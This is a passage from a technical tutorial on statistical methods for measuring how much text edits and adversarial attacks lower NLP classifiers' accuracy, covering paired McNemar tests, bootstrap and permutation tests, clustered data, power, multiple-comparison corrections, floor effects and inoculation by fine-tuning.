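The result is still significant, but the interval widens to between 2.6 and 9.4 points. An unpaired test could miss a smaller drop. If an edit breaks 30 of the 1,000 texts and repairs 10, accuracy falls from 85% to 83%. The paired z is 3.2, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the unpaired z is only 1.2, which is not significant.

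In the main example, an unpaired study would need about 2.15 times as many texts per version to get an equally narrow interval, so the loss of precision is the same as throwing away more than half the data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, happened to find the same factor as the median of 40 comparisons between open language models.

An unpaired test can also find differences that do not exist. Dietterich simulated two algorithms that were each weak on the half of the items where the other was strong, and the unpaired test's false-positive rate was sometimes too high. With real learning algorithms, the rate was acceptable, but the test missed many real differences. Missed differences are the more likely problem in a perturbation test, because a classifier usually gets the same texts right before and after a small edit.

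### Few discordant pairs

The coin-tossing calculation above relies on a normal approximation, which becomes poor when few texts change status. The exact test uses the binomial distribution directly:

p = 2 × (probability of at least max(b, c) heads in b + c tosses)

Suppose an edit breaks nine texts and repairs two. Of the 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible sequences of 11 coin tosses, 55 + 11 + 1 = 67 have nine or more heads, so the exact p-value is 2 × 67/2,048, or 0.065. The approximate test gives a statistic of 49/11 = 4.45 and a p-value of 0.035, which would make the same result significant at the usual 5% level. With five or fewer discordant pairs, the exact test can never reach that level, even if every pair changes in the same direction.

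*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common rule of using the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and Dietterich's corrected version for 25 or more. Kotawala compared five paired tests on simulated sets of 500 items. All had false-positive rates close to the intended 5%, but the exact test was slightly conservative. It and the corrected test detected a real difference about 76% of the time, compared with about 79% for the other three.

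The choice between the approximate and exact tests sometimes decides whether a result counts as significant. Two language models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Kotawala got a p-value of 0.049 from the approximate test and 0.054 from the exact one. These are practically the same amount of evidence, so a tester who picks the test after seeing both p-values is only choosing whether to call the result significant.

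If no text changes status, the standard error formula gives zero, which would suggest a perfectly precise result. But even if none of 60 texts changes, the edit could still break about 5% of texts in general. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same failure for a model that gets every question right or every question wrong. They also found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For a single accuracy, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which standard software can calculate.

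### Bootstrap and permutation tests for F1

McNemar's test compares accuracies, and macro-F1 can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a stance data set has 10 texts labelled "against" and 90 labelled "neutral", and an edit breaks five of the first kind and repairs five of the second:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "Against" texts correct | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Neutral" texts correct | 80 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
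| Accuracy (%) | 88 | 88 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Here b and c are both 5, so McNemar's statistic is zero. The classifier has nevertheless lost most of its ability to recognise "against".

F1 isn't an average of scores for individual texts, so the standard error above doesn't apply to it. Dror and colleagues recommend methods that recalculate the whole score on many artificial samples. The *paired bootstrap* gives a confidence interval:

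1. Draw n texts at random from the test set *with replacement*, so that some texts appear several times and others not at all. Keep each text's correct label and both predictions together.
2. Calculate macro-F1 for the original predictions and for the predictions on the edited versions, and subtract.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 differences. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

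A *permutation test* gives a p-value. Its starting point is that if the edit makes no difference, it doesn't matter which of a text's two predictions came from which version:

1. Calculate the observed difference in macro-F1.
2. Toss a coin for each text, and swap its two predictions if it lands heads.
3. Recalculate the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of 10,000 times, and count how often the size of the difference is at least as large as the observed one, whatever its sign.
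5. Add 1 to this count and divide by 10,001.

For accuracy, the permutation test is the same as the exact McNemar test, apart from the randomness of the coin tosses. If the classifier is right on both versions of a text or wrong on both, swapping the two predictions doesn't change the difference in accuracy, so only the discordant pairs affect the test.

The bootstrap estimates how the drop would vary between samples. The permutation test's null hypothesis is that the two sets of predictions are fully interchangeable, which is a stronger condition than equal macro-F1. An edit that moved predictions from one label to another without changing macro-F1 would violate this null hypothesis.

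Neither method can make up for too little data. With only 10 "against" texts, that label's estimated F1 depends on a handful of predictions, and more resampling doesn't change that. Dror and colleagues consider the bootstrap inappropriate for small test sets, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals for accuracy were too narrow on sets of up to 100 questions.

### Variation over items and over training runs

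All the tests so far concern one trained classifier. Training usually starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same data with different random numbers produces a somewhat different classifier. Dietterich lists four sources of variation in comparisons between learning algorithms: the choice of test items, the choice of training data, randomness in the training procedure, and mislabelled items. McNemar's test doesn't measure the variation from training.

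Scores can vary widely between training runs. When Li and Scarton added their negation phrase to replies about rumours, the target-aware BERTweet averaged an F2 of 0.308 on comments over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.254. They used a paired t-test to compare weighted F2 before and after each edit.

A paired t-test over training runs works as follows. Suppose a tester trains the same model five times, and the edit lowers accuracy on the same 1,000 texts by 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points. The average drop is 6.0 and the standard deviation is 1.58. With R runs:

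t = average drop / (standard deviation / √R) = 6.0 / (1.58 / √5) = 8.5

For five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, which gives 4.0 to 8.0 points. This interval describes how the drop would vary if the tester trained more models and tested them on the same 1,000 texts. With 100 runs it would become very narrow, although the texts might still be unusually easy or hard to disturb. The interval from the test over items describes how the drop would vary if the same trained classifier were tested on new texts, so it leaves out variation between training runs.

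A company that wants to know whether an edit lowers the accuracy of its deployed classifier needs only the test over items. A researcher who claims that a *type* of classifier is vulnerable, such as BERT fine-tuned on a particular data set, needs to account for variation across both test items and training runs. Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for algorithms that are practical to run only once, but a single run can't show how much results vary between runs.

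A simple way to combine the two is to average each text's drop over all the runs, calculate the standard error over texts, and add the variation over runs:

combined standard error = √(standard error over items² + standard error over runs²)

If the first standard error is 1.2 points and the second is 0.7, the combined standard error is 1.4 points. This is a slight overestimate, because some of the noise is counted in both terms. With only a few runs, the interval should use a multiplier somewhat above 1.96.

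Prompted language models add another kind of variation, since many of them choose their words partly at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this *prediction noise* from the *data noise* that comes from the choice of questions. A tester can measure prediction noise by asking the same question again. In a perturbation test, it creates discordant pairs in both directions, which inflates the share of texts that changed status (14%) but doesn't bias the 6-point drop.

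The tester can run the classifier twice on the unedited texts to see how many change status without any edit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model. If 8% of the texts change status between the two runs, the 14% is much weaker evidence that the edits had an effect.

Averaging several answers per text reduces the prediction noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the study can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against making the model less random just for the test, because that changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the variation between questions.

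### Many replies to one source post

The calculations above assume that the texts are independent. In the Twitter test set that Li and Scarton used, about 1,010 replies belong to 56 conversations, an average of 18 each. Replies to the same post share a topic and often vocabulary, so an edit that misleads the classifier on one may mislead it on others, and the replies provide less information than the same number of unrelated texts would.

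If each source post has m replies, and ρ is the correlation between the scores (1, 0 or −1) of two replies to the same post, the variance of the average drop grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 1,000 texts are replies to 50 posts, with 20 replies each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so the replies provide about as much information as 345 independent texts. The standard error rises from 1.17 to 1.99 points, and the interval widens from 3.7–8.3 to 2.1–9.9 points.

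The correlation that matters is between the *changes*. If the classifier does badly on all the replies to one post, both before and after the edit, the difficulty cancels out within each pair. Kotawala measured this correlation for neighbouring models in a ranking on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The median was only 0.001, but it was 0.036 for one pair of models whose 6.6-point gap came mostly from certain subjects. With an average of 859 questions per subject, this raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621.

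The correction in that example is needed only if the 14 subjects represent a wider range, not if they are the only subjects of interest. Source posts are nearly always a sample, because future rumours will start from different posts.

When posts differ in size, a *cluster bootstrap* is easier to use. The tester follows the steps of the paired bootstrap but draws whole posts, each with all its replies. Miller gives a formula that does much the same for averages. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the formula tripled the standard error of a model's score. *evalci* (2026) presents software for such paired and clustered comparisons.

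Edited texts can form clusters even if the originals don't. Five edited versions of each of 1,000 texts give 5,000 pairs but only 1,000 independent texts, so the tester should resample each original together with all its edited versions. Templates, like those in CheckList, create the same problem on a larger scale.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from a large pool and scored a language model on them. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. These figures describe variation in scores, not in drops in accuracy, and pairing would probably remove some of the extra variation.

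The cluster bootstrap also becomes unreliable when there are few clusters. With ten templates, Qiu's nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. In a second experiment, on coding tasks that all came from one software project, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was only one cluster to resample. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier data with more clusters and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For accuracy on the maths problems, these wider intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

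### How many items, and how many tests

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. For a paired test, it depends on the number of texts, the size of the drop and the share of texts that change status. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimate it by simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. In their example of 500 items, only the first model is right on 6% of items and only the second is right on 4%, so the true difference is 2 points. They draw many random data sets with these proportions, apply McNemar's test to each, and find a significant difference in only about 25% of them.

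The significant results also overestimated the true difference, by a factor of 1.9 on average, because with so little power only samples with an unusually large difference pass the test. With 2,000 items, the power rose to nearly 80% and the overestimate fell to a factor of 1.1.

A formula gives a similar answer without simulation. If d is the share of discordant pairs and δ the true drop, both as fractions, the number of independent texts needed for 80% power at the 5% level is roughly:

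n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

| True drop (points) | Texts needed if 7% change status | Texts needed if 14% change status |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 2,700 |
| 1 | 5,500 | 11,000 |

To calculate the required sample size, the tester should use the smallest drop that would matter in practice and estimate d from a pilot test or an earlier study. If the texts are clustered, the tester should multiply the result by the design effect. Power calculated after the test from the observed drop adds no information beyond the p-value.

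Many published perturbation tests find drops of 20 points or more, which a few hundred texts are plenty to detect. Power matters most when a tester finds no significant drop and wants to call the classifier robust. The tester can better support that claim by deciding in advance how large a drop would be harmless, say 3 points, and then checking whether the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below that limit.

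A tester who tries 20 harmless edits should expect about one to produce a significant result by chance. To control this with the *Holm correction*, the tester sorts the p-values of the k tests from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/k, the second with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. With five edits, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.01 to count as significant. *IRTIQA* (2026) combines this correction with McNemar's test to compare how AI agents handle the same tasks in English, Urdu and a mixture of the two. In 2017, Dror and colleagues found that only three of 110 conference papers that should have corrected for multiple tests did so.

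### Why search attacks need a different comparison

McNemar's test is almost uninformative for a search attack. The attack skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong, so c, the number of texts that change from wrong to right, is always zero. Six successes in 1,000 texts would then give an exact p-value of 0.03, even though the attack is nearly useless.

The null hypothesis that errors and repairs are equally likely is also wrong here, because a search tries many edits and keeps one that produces an error. The search can succeed even if the edits have no effect. Suppose a prompted model answers partly at random and gets a certain text wrong 2% of the time. An attack that sends the *unchanged* text 100 times has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one error. With such a model, the tester should rerun each successful edit several times before counting it.

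A more useful comparison is with random edits that follow the same rules and get the same number of tries:

1. Take all the texts that the classifier originally gets right.
2. Run the attack on each one, with a limit of, say, 100 queries.
3. For each text, generate random edits that meet the same constraints on meaning, grammar and number of changed words. Query the classifier on each until one causes an error or the 100 queries run out.
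4. Apply McNemar's test to the two outcomes for each text, with b as the number of texts that only the attack flipped and c as the number that only the random edits flipped.

Suppose the classifier gets 850 texts right, and the results are:

| | Random edits succeed | Random edits fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 220 | 180 |
| Attack fails | 30 | 420 |

The attack flips 400 texts (47%) and the random edits flip 250 (29%), so errors are fairly easy to find even without guidance. The attack's search adds 17.6 points to the success rate, with a 95% interval of 14.5 to 20.8. The test statistic for this difference is (180 − 30)² / 210 = 107.

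The random edits should get the full 100 queries even where the attack needed only 10, since the attack could also have used 100. Jin and colleagues' test with randomly chosen words still let TextFooler pick the most damaging synonym for each word, so it measures the benefit of choosing the right words to replace, not that of the whole search.

### What to report

A results table for a controlled edit should give both discordant counts, because a reader can't recover them from the two accuracies. With b, c and n, anyone can recalculate the drop, the interval and McNemar's test. Here is the main example, with an invented control edit added:

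| Edit | Texts (source posts) | Training runs | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Correct, then wrong | Wrong, then correct | Drop in points (95% interval) | McNemar's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit under test | 1,000 (1,000) | 1 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 100 | 40 | 6.0 (3.7 to 8.3) | < 0.001 |
| Control edit | 1,000 (1,000) | 1 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 45 | 35 | 1.0 (−0.8 to 2.8) | 0.26 |

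The first p-value is significant and the second isn't, but that alone doesn't prove that the two edits have different effects. To test for a difference, the tester can pair the classifier's results on the two edited versions of each text and apply McNemar's test.

For a search attack, the table should instead give the number of originally correct texts, the query limit, the success rates of the attack and the random edits, and the difference between those rates with its interval.

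## Testing whether one classifier drops more than another

A tester who has measured one classifier's drop often wants to know whether another classifier drops less. A common mistake is to test each drop separately and compare the verdicts. Suppose classifiers A and B label the same 1,000 texts before and after an edit:

| Classifier | Correct, then wrong | Wrong, then correct | Drop in points (95% interval) | McNemar's p |
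|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 42 | 2.8 (0.7 to 4.9) | 0.008 |
| B | 60 | 42 | 1.8 (−0.2 to 3.8) | 0.07 |

A's drop is significant at the 5% level and B's isn't, so it is tempting to call A less robust. But the edit broke only 10 more texts for A than for B. The standard errors of the two drops are 1.05 and 1.01 points. If the drops were independent, as they would be if each classifier had its own 1,000 texts, the calculation would be:

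standard error of the difference = √(1.05² + 1.01²) = 1.46 points

z = (2.8 − 1.8) / 1.46 = 0.7

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

"The Difference Between 'Significant' and 'Not Significant' is not Itself Statistically Significant" (Gelman and Stern, 2006) makes the general point. Born (2019), in *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"*, uses their numbers in a classroom example about two drugs that help mice stay on a rotating rod. One drug adds 25 seconds and the other 10, each with a standard error of 10, so the p-values are 0.012 and 0.32. Most students vote that the first drug is better, but the 15-second difference between the drugs has a standard error of 14 and a p-value of 0.29.

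This can happen even when neither p-value is close to 0.05. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, points out that two runs of the same experiment could easily give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, because those results are only 1.1 standard errors apart.

The mistake is still widespread in other fields. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed a sex-dependent effect. In 111 of them, the researchers tested males and females separately and treated the differing p-values as evidence of a sex difference. Only 48 papers compared the two effects and reported a result that supported the title.

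### Subtracting the changes text by text

A and B labelled the same texts, so the tester can compare them more precisely than the calculation above does. With the same scores as for a single drop (1 for a broken text, −1 for a repaired one and 0 otherwise), the tester subtracts one classifier's change from the other's:

difference for one text = change under A − change under B

The average of these differences is the difference between the two drops, and the test asks whether that average could be zero. The table gives one way, invented for illustration, in which the counts for A and B could combine:

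| | B: broken | B: unchanged | B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: broken | 40 | 29 | 1 |
| A: unchanged | 19 | 852 | 17 |
| A: repaired | 1 | 17 | 24 |

The difference is 1 for 46 texts (29 + 17), −1 for 36 (19 + 17), 2 for one text, −2 for another and 0 for the rest. The average is 10/1,000, or 1.0 point, and the average squared difference is 90/1,000:

standard error = √(0.090 − 0.010²) / √1000 = 0.95 points

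z = 1.0 / 0.95 = 1.05

The p-value is 0.29. The standard error is about a third smaller than before because the edit often affected A and B in the same way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains the gain through the covariance, which is positive when two systems respond similarly to the same items:

variance of the difference = variance of A's changes + variance of B's changes − 2 × covariance

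The result can depend on how many of the same texts change for both classifiers. Suppose the edit breaks the same 60 texts for both and repairs the same 42, and A also has 10 more broken texts and no other changes. The counts in the first table stay the same, but the standard error falls to 0.31 points and z rises to 3.2. The intervals for the two drops still overlap heavily, so overlapping intervals don't show that two drops are equal. The test requires both classifiers' results for each text.

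When the two classifiers' changes differ on only a few texts, a *sign-flip test* is safer than the normal approximation. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) uses one to compare pairs of models over many data sets. The test works like the permutation test for F1, but the tester randomly flips the signs of the differences instead of swapping predictions. If there are 10 differences and all have the same sign, only 2 of the 1,024 possible sets of signs give a total that extreme, so p is about 0.002.

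Scores like macro-F1 are computed over a whole data set, so they can't be compared text by text. Yang and colleagues use a paired t-test for measures that have a value for every text and a bootstrap for the others. To compare two classifiers' drops in macro-F1, the tester can use a paired bootstrap that keeps each text's four predictions together, one from each classifier on the original and perturbed versions.

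### Absolute drop, relative drop and score after the edit

Two classifiers can also change places depending on how the tester measures robustness:

absolute drop = score before − score after

relative drop = absolute drop / score before

Another option is to compare only the scores after the edit. These are the weighted F2 scores from the 2023 experiment in which Li and Scarton put "False is not true and" before every reply to a rumour:

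| Classifier | Before | After | Absolute drop | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, target-oblivious | 0.477 | 0.243 | 0.234 | 49 |
| BERTweet, target-aware | 0.435 | 0.272 | 0.163 | 37 |
| Hierarchical-BERT | 0.235 | 0.148 | 0.087 | 37 |

The target-aware BERTweet did better than the target-oblivious one on all three measures, but by different amounts. Its absolute drop was 0.071 smaller, while its final score was only 0.029 higher because it had started 0.042 lower.

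Compared with the target-aware BERTweet, Hierarchical-BERT had about half the absolute drop, the same relative drop and a much lower final score. Reporting only one of these measures could therefore make it look more robust, equally robust or less useful.

Li and Scarton tested whether each classifier's score changed, but not whether one changed more than another. They trained each version of BERTweet five times, so a two-sample t-test could compare the five drops from one version with the five from the other. This would require the weighted F2 of every run before and after the edit. (The runs don't form natural pairs unless the two versions shared their random numbers.) If the drops have the same standard deviation in both versions, the 0.071 difference between the versions' average drops is significant only if that standard deviation is below about 0.049. After the edit, the target-aware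 version's F2 on supporting replies had a standard deviation of 0.122. This F2 has a weight of 0.40, so its variation alone would give the weighted score a standard deviation of about 0.049, and the difference may or may not be significant.

To generalise to new rumours with a cluster bootstrap, the tester also needs the four predictions for each reply and the conversation that reply belongs to.

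BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet also lost a smaller share of their scores when they had the source tweet. However, four independent results would all agree in direction by chance one time in eight, and these results are not independent because all four models used the same replies.

### Floor effects

Hierarchical-BERT's small absolute drop is partly a *floor effect*, because a classifier with a low starting score has little left to lose. Suppose a task has two equally common labels and an edit reduces every classifier to guessing. All of them fall to about 50%, so a classifier that started at 90% loses 40 points and one that started at 55% loses only 5. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn that unequal starting levels can create spurious differences between effects.

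Relative drops don't solve this, because guessing still earns some points. They would be 44% and 9% here. It is better to divide by the distance to the floor:

share of the range lost = (before − after) / (before − floor)

Both classifiers then lose 100%.

For the rumour data, one possible floor is the score of a classifier that always answers "deny". About 92 of the 1,010 replies are denials, so its precision on that label is 0.091, its recall is 1 and its F2 is 0.33. Its weighted F2 is 0.40 × 0.33, or 0.13. The target-aware BERTweet lost 54% of its margin over this floor, the target-oblivious one 68% and Hierarchical-BERT 86%. Hierarchical-BERT had the smallest absolute drop of the three, but after the edit it scored little better than the classifier that always answers "deny".

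The corrected measure becomes unstable near the floor. Branch-LSTM started at 0.150, so a change of 0.01 would move its result by about 60 percentage points. A classifier can also fall below this floor, because other constant answers score lower.

Another approach is to compare the classifiers only on texts that both got right before the edits. Both then start at 100% accuracy, but the weaker classifier's correct answers probably include more lucky guesses, which an edit can easily overturn. Classifiers can also be compared by rank, which avoids the accuracy scale. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), a study of image classifiers, measures how far a model moves up or down an accuracy ranking as the images get noisier. But the model that starts in first place can't move up, however robust it is.

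### Ten stance data sets and the resilience score

*Stance Detection Benchmark* (Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2021) compares two ways of training stance classifiers. One fine-tunes a separate BERT model on each of ten data sets, which include tweets, news articles and debate forum posts. The other fine-tunes a single model on all ten, starting from a version of BERT already trained on the GLUE tasks.

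They then applied three edits to every test text. They paraphrased it by machine translation into German and back, added two typos to each input, or put "false is not true and" before every sentence. These are the macro-F1 scores, averaged over the ten data sets and five training runs:

| Test texts | Separate models (%) | Joint model (%) | Relative drop, separate (%) | Relative drop, joint (%) |
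|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.8 | 67.0 | – | – |
| Misspelled | 55.7 | 57.7 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| With negation | 59.1 | 58.7 | 4.3 | 12.3 |
| Paraphrased | 60.1 | 63.8 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

The joint model lost more under every edit, yet it still had the higher score on misspelled and paraphrased texts.

To combine the three edits, Schiller and colleagues used the *resilience score* of Thorne and colleagues. It is an average of the scores after each edit, weighted by the share c of edited texts that count as valid:

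resilience = sum of (c × score after the edit) / sum of c

The values of c were 0.584 for misspelling, 1 for negation and 0.484 for paraphrase. For the separate models this gives:

(0.584 × 55.7 + 1 × 59.1 + 0.484 × 60.1) / 2.068 = 58.4%

The joint model got 59.6%, which makes it look slightly more robust. Schiller and colleagues objected that this ignores the starting score, so they adapted the formula. Their version simplifies to:

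adapted resilience = 100% − |original score − resilience|

The separate models got 96.6% and the joint model 92.7%, which reverses the ranking.

The adapted score, which Schiller and colleagues call relative, measures an absolute drop in points, so it favours classifiers that score low before the edits. A classifier that gives every text the same label would get 100%. Because the score uses an absolute value, an edit that raised a classifier's results would count against it. A gain under one edit can also cancel a loss under another.

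The weights are also poorly supported. Negation gets almost half the total weight because the researchers assumed that the phrase never changes the stance, which is doubtful for replies to rumours. They judged the typos with a readability formula based on the number of words, sentences and syllables, which reveals little about whether the stance survived. Two annotators accepted 48.4% of the paraphrases, whereas Schiller and colleagues reported 63% in the 2020 preprint, where one of the researchers had judged them alone.

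Floor effects explain part of the gap between the two kinds of training. On one set of forum debates, the separate model's original macro-F1 was 0.317, lower than the 0.337 from random guessing. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, it was 0.535 against 0.486. These models had almost nothing to lose. On four of the ten data sets, however, the original scores of the separate and joint models were within 1.5 points of each other. The table shows how much further the joint model fell, calculated from the published scores for each data set:

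| Edit | All ten data sets (points) | Four with similar starting scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Negation | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Paraphrase | 1.4 | 0.4 |

When starting scores are similar, the gap nearly disappears for paraphrase and halves for negation. The gap for negation is the most convincing, since the joint model's score fell further on all ten data sets. A sign-flip test over the data sets gives a p-value of 0.002, but this overstates the evidence because all ten joint results come from one model.

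Schiller and colleagues suggest that the joint model had overfitted to biases in its large training set, such as a link between "not" and negative labels. To support this, they trained both kinds of model on less data. With 10% of the training data, the gap in adapted resilience shrank from 3.9 points to 1.5. But the original scores also fell, from 67.0% to 58.6% for the joint model and from 61.8% to 49.0% for the separate ones, so both scores had less room to fall under perturbation.

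A comparison at similar starting scores partly supports them. With 30% of the data, the joint model started at 63.2% and lost 5.4 points in the weighted average. The separate models with all their data started at 61.8% and lost 3.4 points.

Even so, the joint model may have learned to give negation too much weight from GLUE rather than from the ten stance data sets, because GLUE includes MultiNLI, where "not" is a strong cue for contradiction. Schiller and colleagues also trained a joint model without GLUE and separate models with it, but they didn't test these on the edited texts. Doing so would show which part of the training made the difference.

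The joint model is usually still the better choice. If a share q of incoming texts contained the negation phrase, the joint model's expected score would be roughly (1 − q) × 67.0 + q × 58.7. The separate models would score higher only if q were above about 92%.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Four classifiers form six pairs, and testing each pair under five edits takes 30 tests, so the tester needs to correct for chance results.

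Each of the 30 tests has to compare two classifiers' drops. Counting the edits that cause a significant drop in each classifier, say four for A and two for B, doesn't compare the drops, even with corrected p-values. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* criticises the same practice in genetics, where researchers list the genes that respond significantly in each of two groups and then compare the lists.

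The Holm correction limits the chance of getting any false positives among the tests it covers. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) applies it to comparisons between six pairs of language models on 900 programming tasks. The researchers measured how far a paraphrase of each task was from the original wording when a model first failed, then ran a paired t-test on the differences between the two models in each pair. They used ten measures of distance, which makes 60 tests, so the correction is much stricter if it covers all 60 together than if it covers six at a time.

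A less strict aim is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Benjamini and Hochberg's method from 1995 works as follows:

1. Sort the k p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank i with 0.05 × i/k.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold. Count that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

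Here is an invented example with three pairs of classifiers and two edits, which makes six tests:

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant with Holm? | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant with Benjamini–Hochberg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | Yes | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.0100 | No | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.0167 | No | 0.0333 | No |
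| 5 | 0.200 | 0.0250 | No | 0.0417 | No |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.0500 | No | 0.0500 | No |

Without a correction, four of the six differences would count as significant. Holm leaves one and Benjamini–Hochberg three.

Holm's method suits a paper that will single out one classifier as less robust, because one false positive would mislead readers. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a developer who is screening dozens of edits for weaknesses and will retest the promising ones on new texts. The Benjamini–Hochberg method guarantees this control only when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. Comparisons between classifiers may violate this condition, since an unusually large drop for B makes A look better against B and B look worse against C. Holm's guarantee holds however the tests are related.

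## What a drop does and does not show about a classifier

When Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, the accuracy of the NLI model NB fell from 74.2% to 39.5%. People could use this result to support claims ranging from "NB gets some odd sentences wrong" to "language models are fragile". The table lists these claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
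|---|---|
| The classifier can fail | One edited text that keeps its label and that the classifier gets wrong |
| This edit lowers accuracy on this data set | Results for all the texts or a random sample, with a paired test |
| The classifier relies on a certain cue | A control edit without the cue, and errors of the kind that the cue would cause |
| A family of models can't handle a phenomenon | Several training runs, varied examples of the phenomenon, and signs that training on more of them wouldn't help |
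| The classifier is generally fragile | Many kinds of edit on several tasks, chosen before seeing any results |

NB's result shows that adding this phrase lowers the model's accuracy on MultiNLI. It is weak evidence that NB relies on "not" as a cue, because adding "and true is true", which has no "not", caused a drop more than three quarters as large. It is weaker still as evidence that models like NB can't handle negation. Handling negation mostly means noticing when "not" changes the answer, as in "The shop is not open." A model could do that and still be misled by the added phrase, where "not" has no bearing on the answer.

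### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A low score on edited texts may mean that the training data contained nothing similar, or that the model can't learn to deal with such texts. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell which. The tester gives a trained model a small dose of the edited texts, as in a vaccination:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the original test set and on the edited one. The difference is the gap.
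2. Train the model further on a small number of edited texts with correct labels, keeping these separate from the edited test set. Stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the data.
3. Measure both accuracies again.

Three outcomes are of interest:

| Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy on edited texts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Rises to about the same level | The original training data lacked variety |
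| Stays high | Stays low | The model has a weakness that a little more data doesn't fix |
| Falls | May or may not rise | The edited texts conflict with the original ones, for example because their labels follow different patterns |

Liu and colleagues tried this on five of the stress tests with two models that predate BERT, ESIM and the decomposable attention model. On both the negation test and the word overlap test, 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MultiNLI training set, closed over 90% of ESIM's gap, and its accuracy on the original texts stayed high. The researchers concluded that models probably fail these two tests because of holes in the training data, not because they cannot capture meaning.

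This conclusion is a little too strong. Every edited text in the negation test ends with the same five words, so ESIM may have learned only to ignore those words. Another tautology, such as "and ice is not steam", might still mislead it. To find out, a tester could inoculate the model with one set of tautologies and test it on another.

Inoculation made little difference to accuracy on misspellings or long premises. ESIM had little to regain on long premises, where its accuracy was only 2.5% lower than on the originals. The researchers also trained a version of ESIM that reads the characters in each word, and it did no better at adapting to misspellings. They describe this second outcome as a fundamental weakness of the model. But a few hundred examples may be too few to learn from, because people can misspell a word in many ways, whereas the added tautology is always the same.

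On the numerical test, ESIM closed the gap with 100 examples and the other model did so with 750, but both became much worse at the original task. Naik and colleagues designed this test to measure reasoning about quantities, which no model is likely to learn from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules get more than 80% of it right. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled "neutral". A model that learns this pattern gets a third of the test right without comparing any numbers.

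They got a similar result on Jia and Liang's reading test, where the distracting sentence always comes at the end of the passage. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage gives the answer, John Elway, and the added sentence mentions a quarterback with the number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Training BiDAF, a reading model of the time, on 400 such examples closed over 60% of the gap but lowered its score on the original passages by 7%. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence, even when that sentence contained the answer.

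The method requires edited texts with a fairly even mix of labels. In the antonym test, every pair is a contradiction, so a model could appear to recover by always answering "contradiction". The result can also depend on the number of examples, so the researchers tried several amounts. The tester must also be able to train the model, which rules out many commercial services.

### Differences between training runs

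A claim about a family of models also requires results from more than one trained model. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several models ten times each, changing only the random seed. Accuracy barely varied on the ordinary MultiNLI development sets, but on the numerical stress test the best and worst runs of the same model could differ by 10 points.

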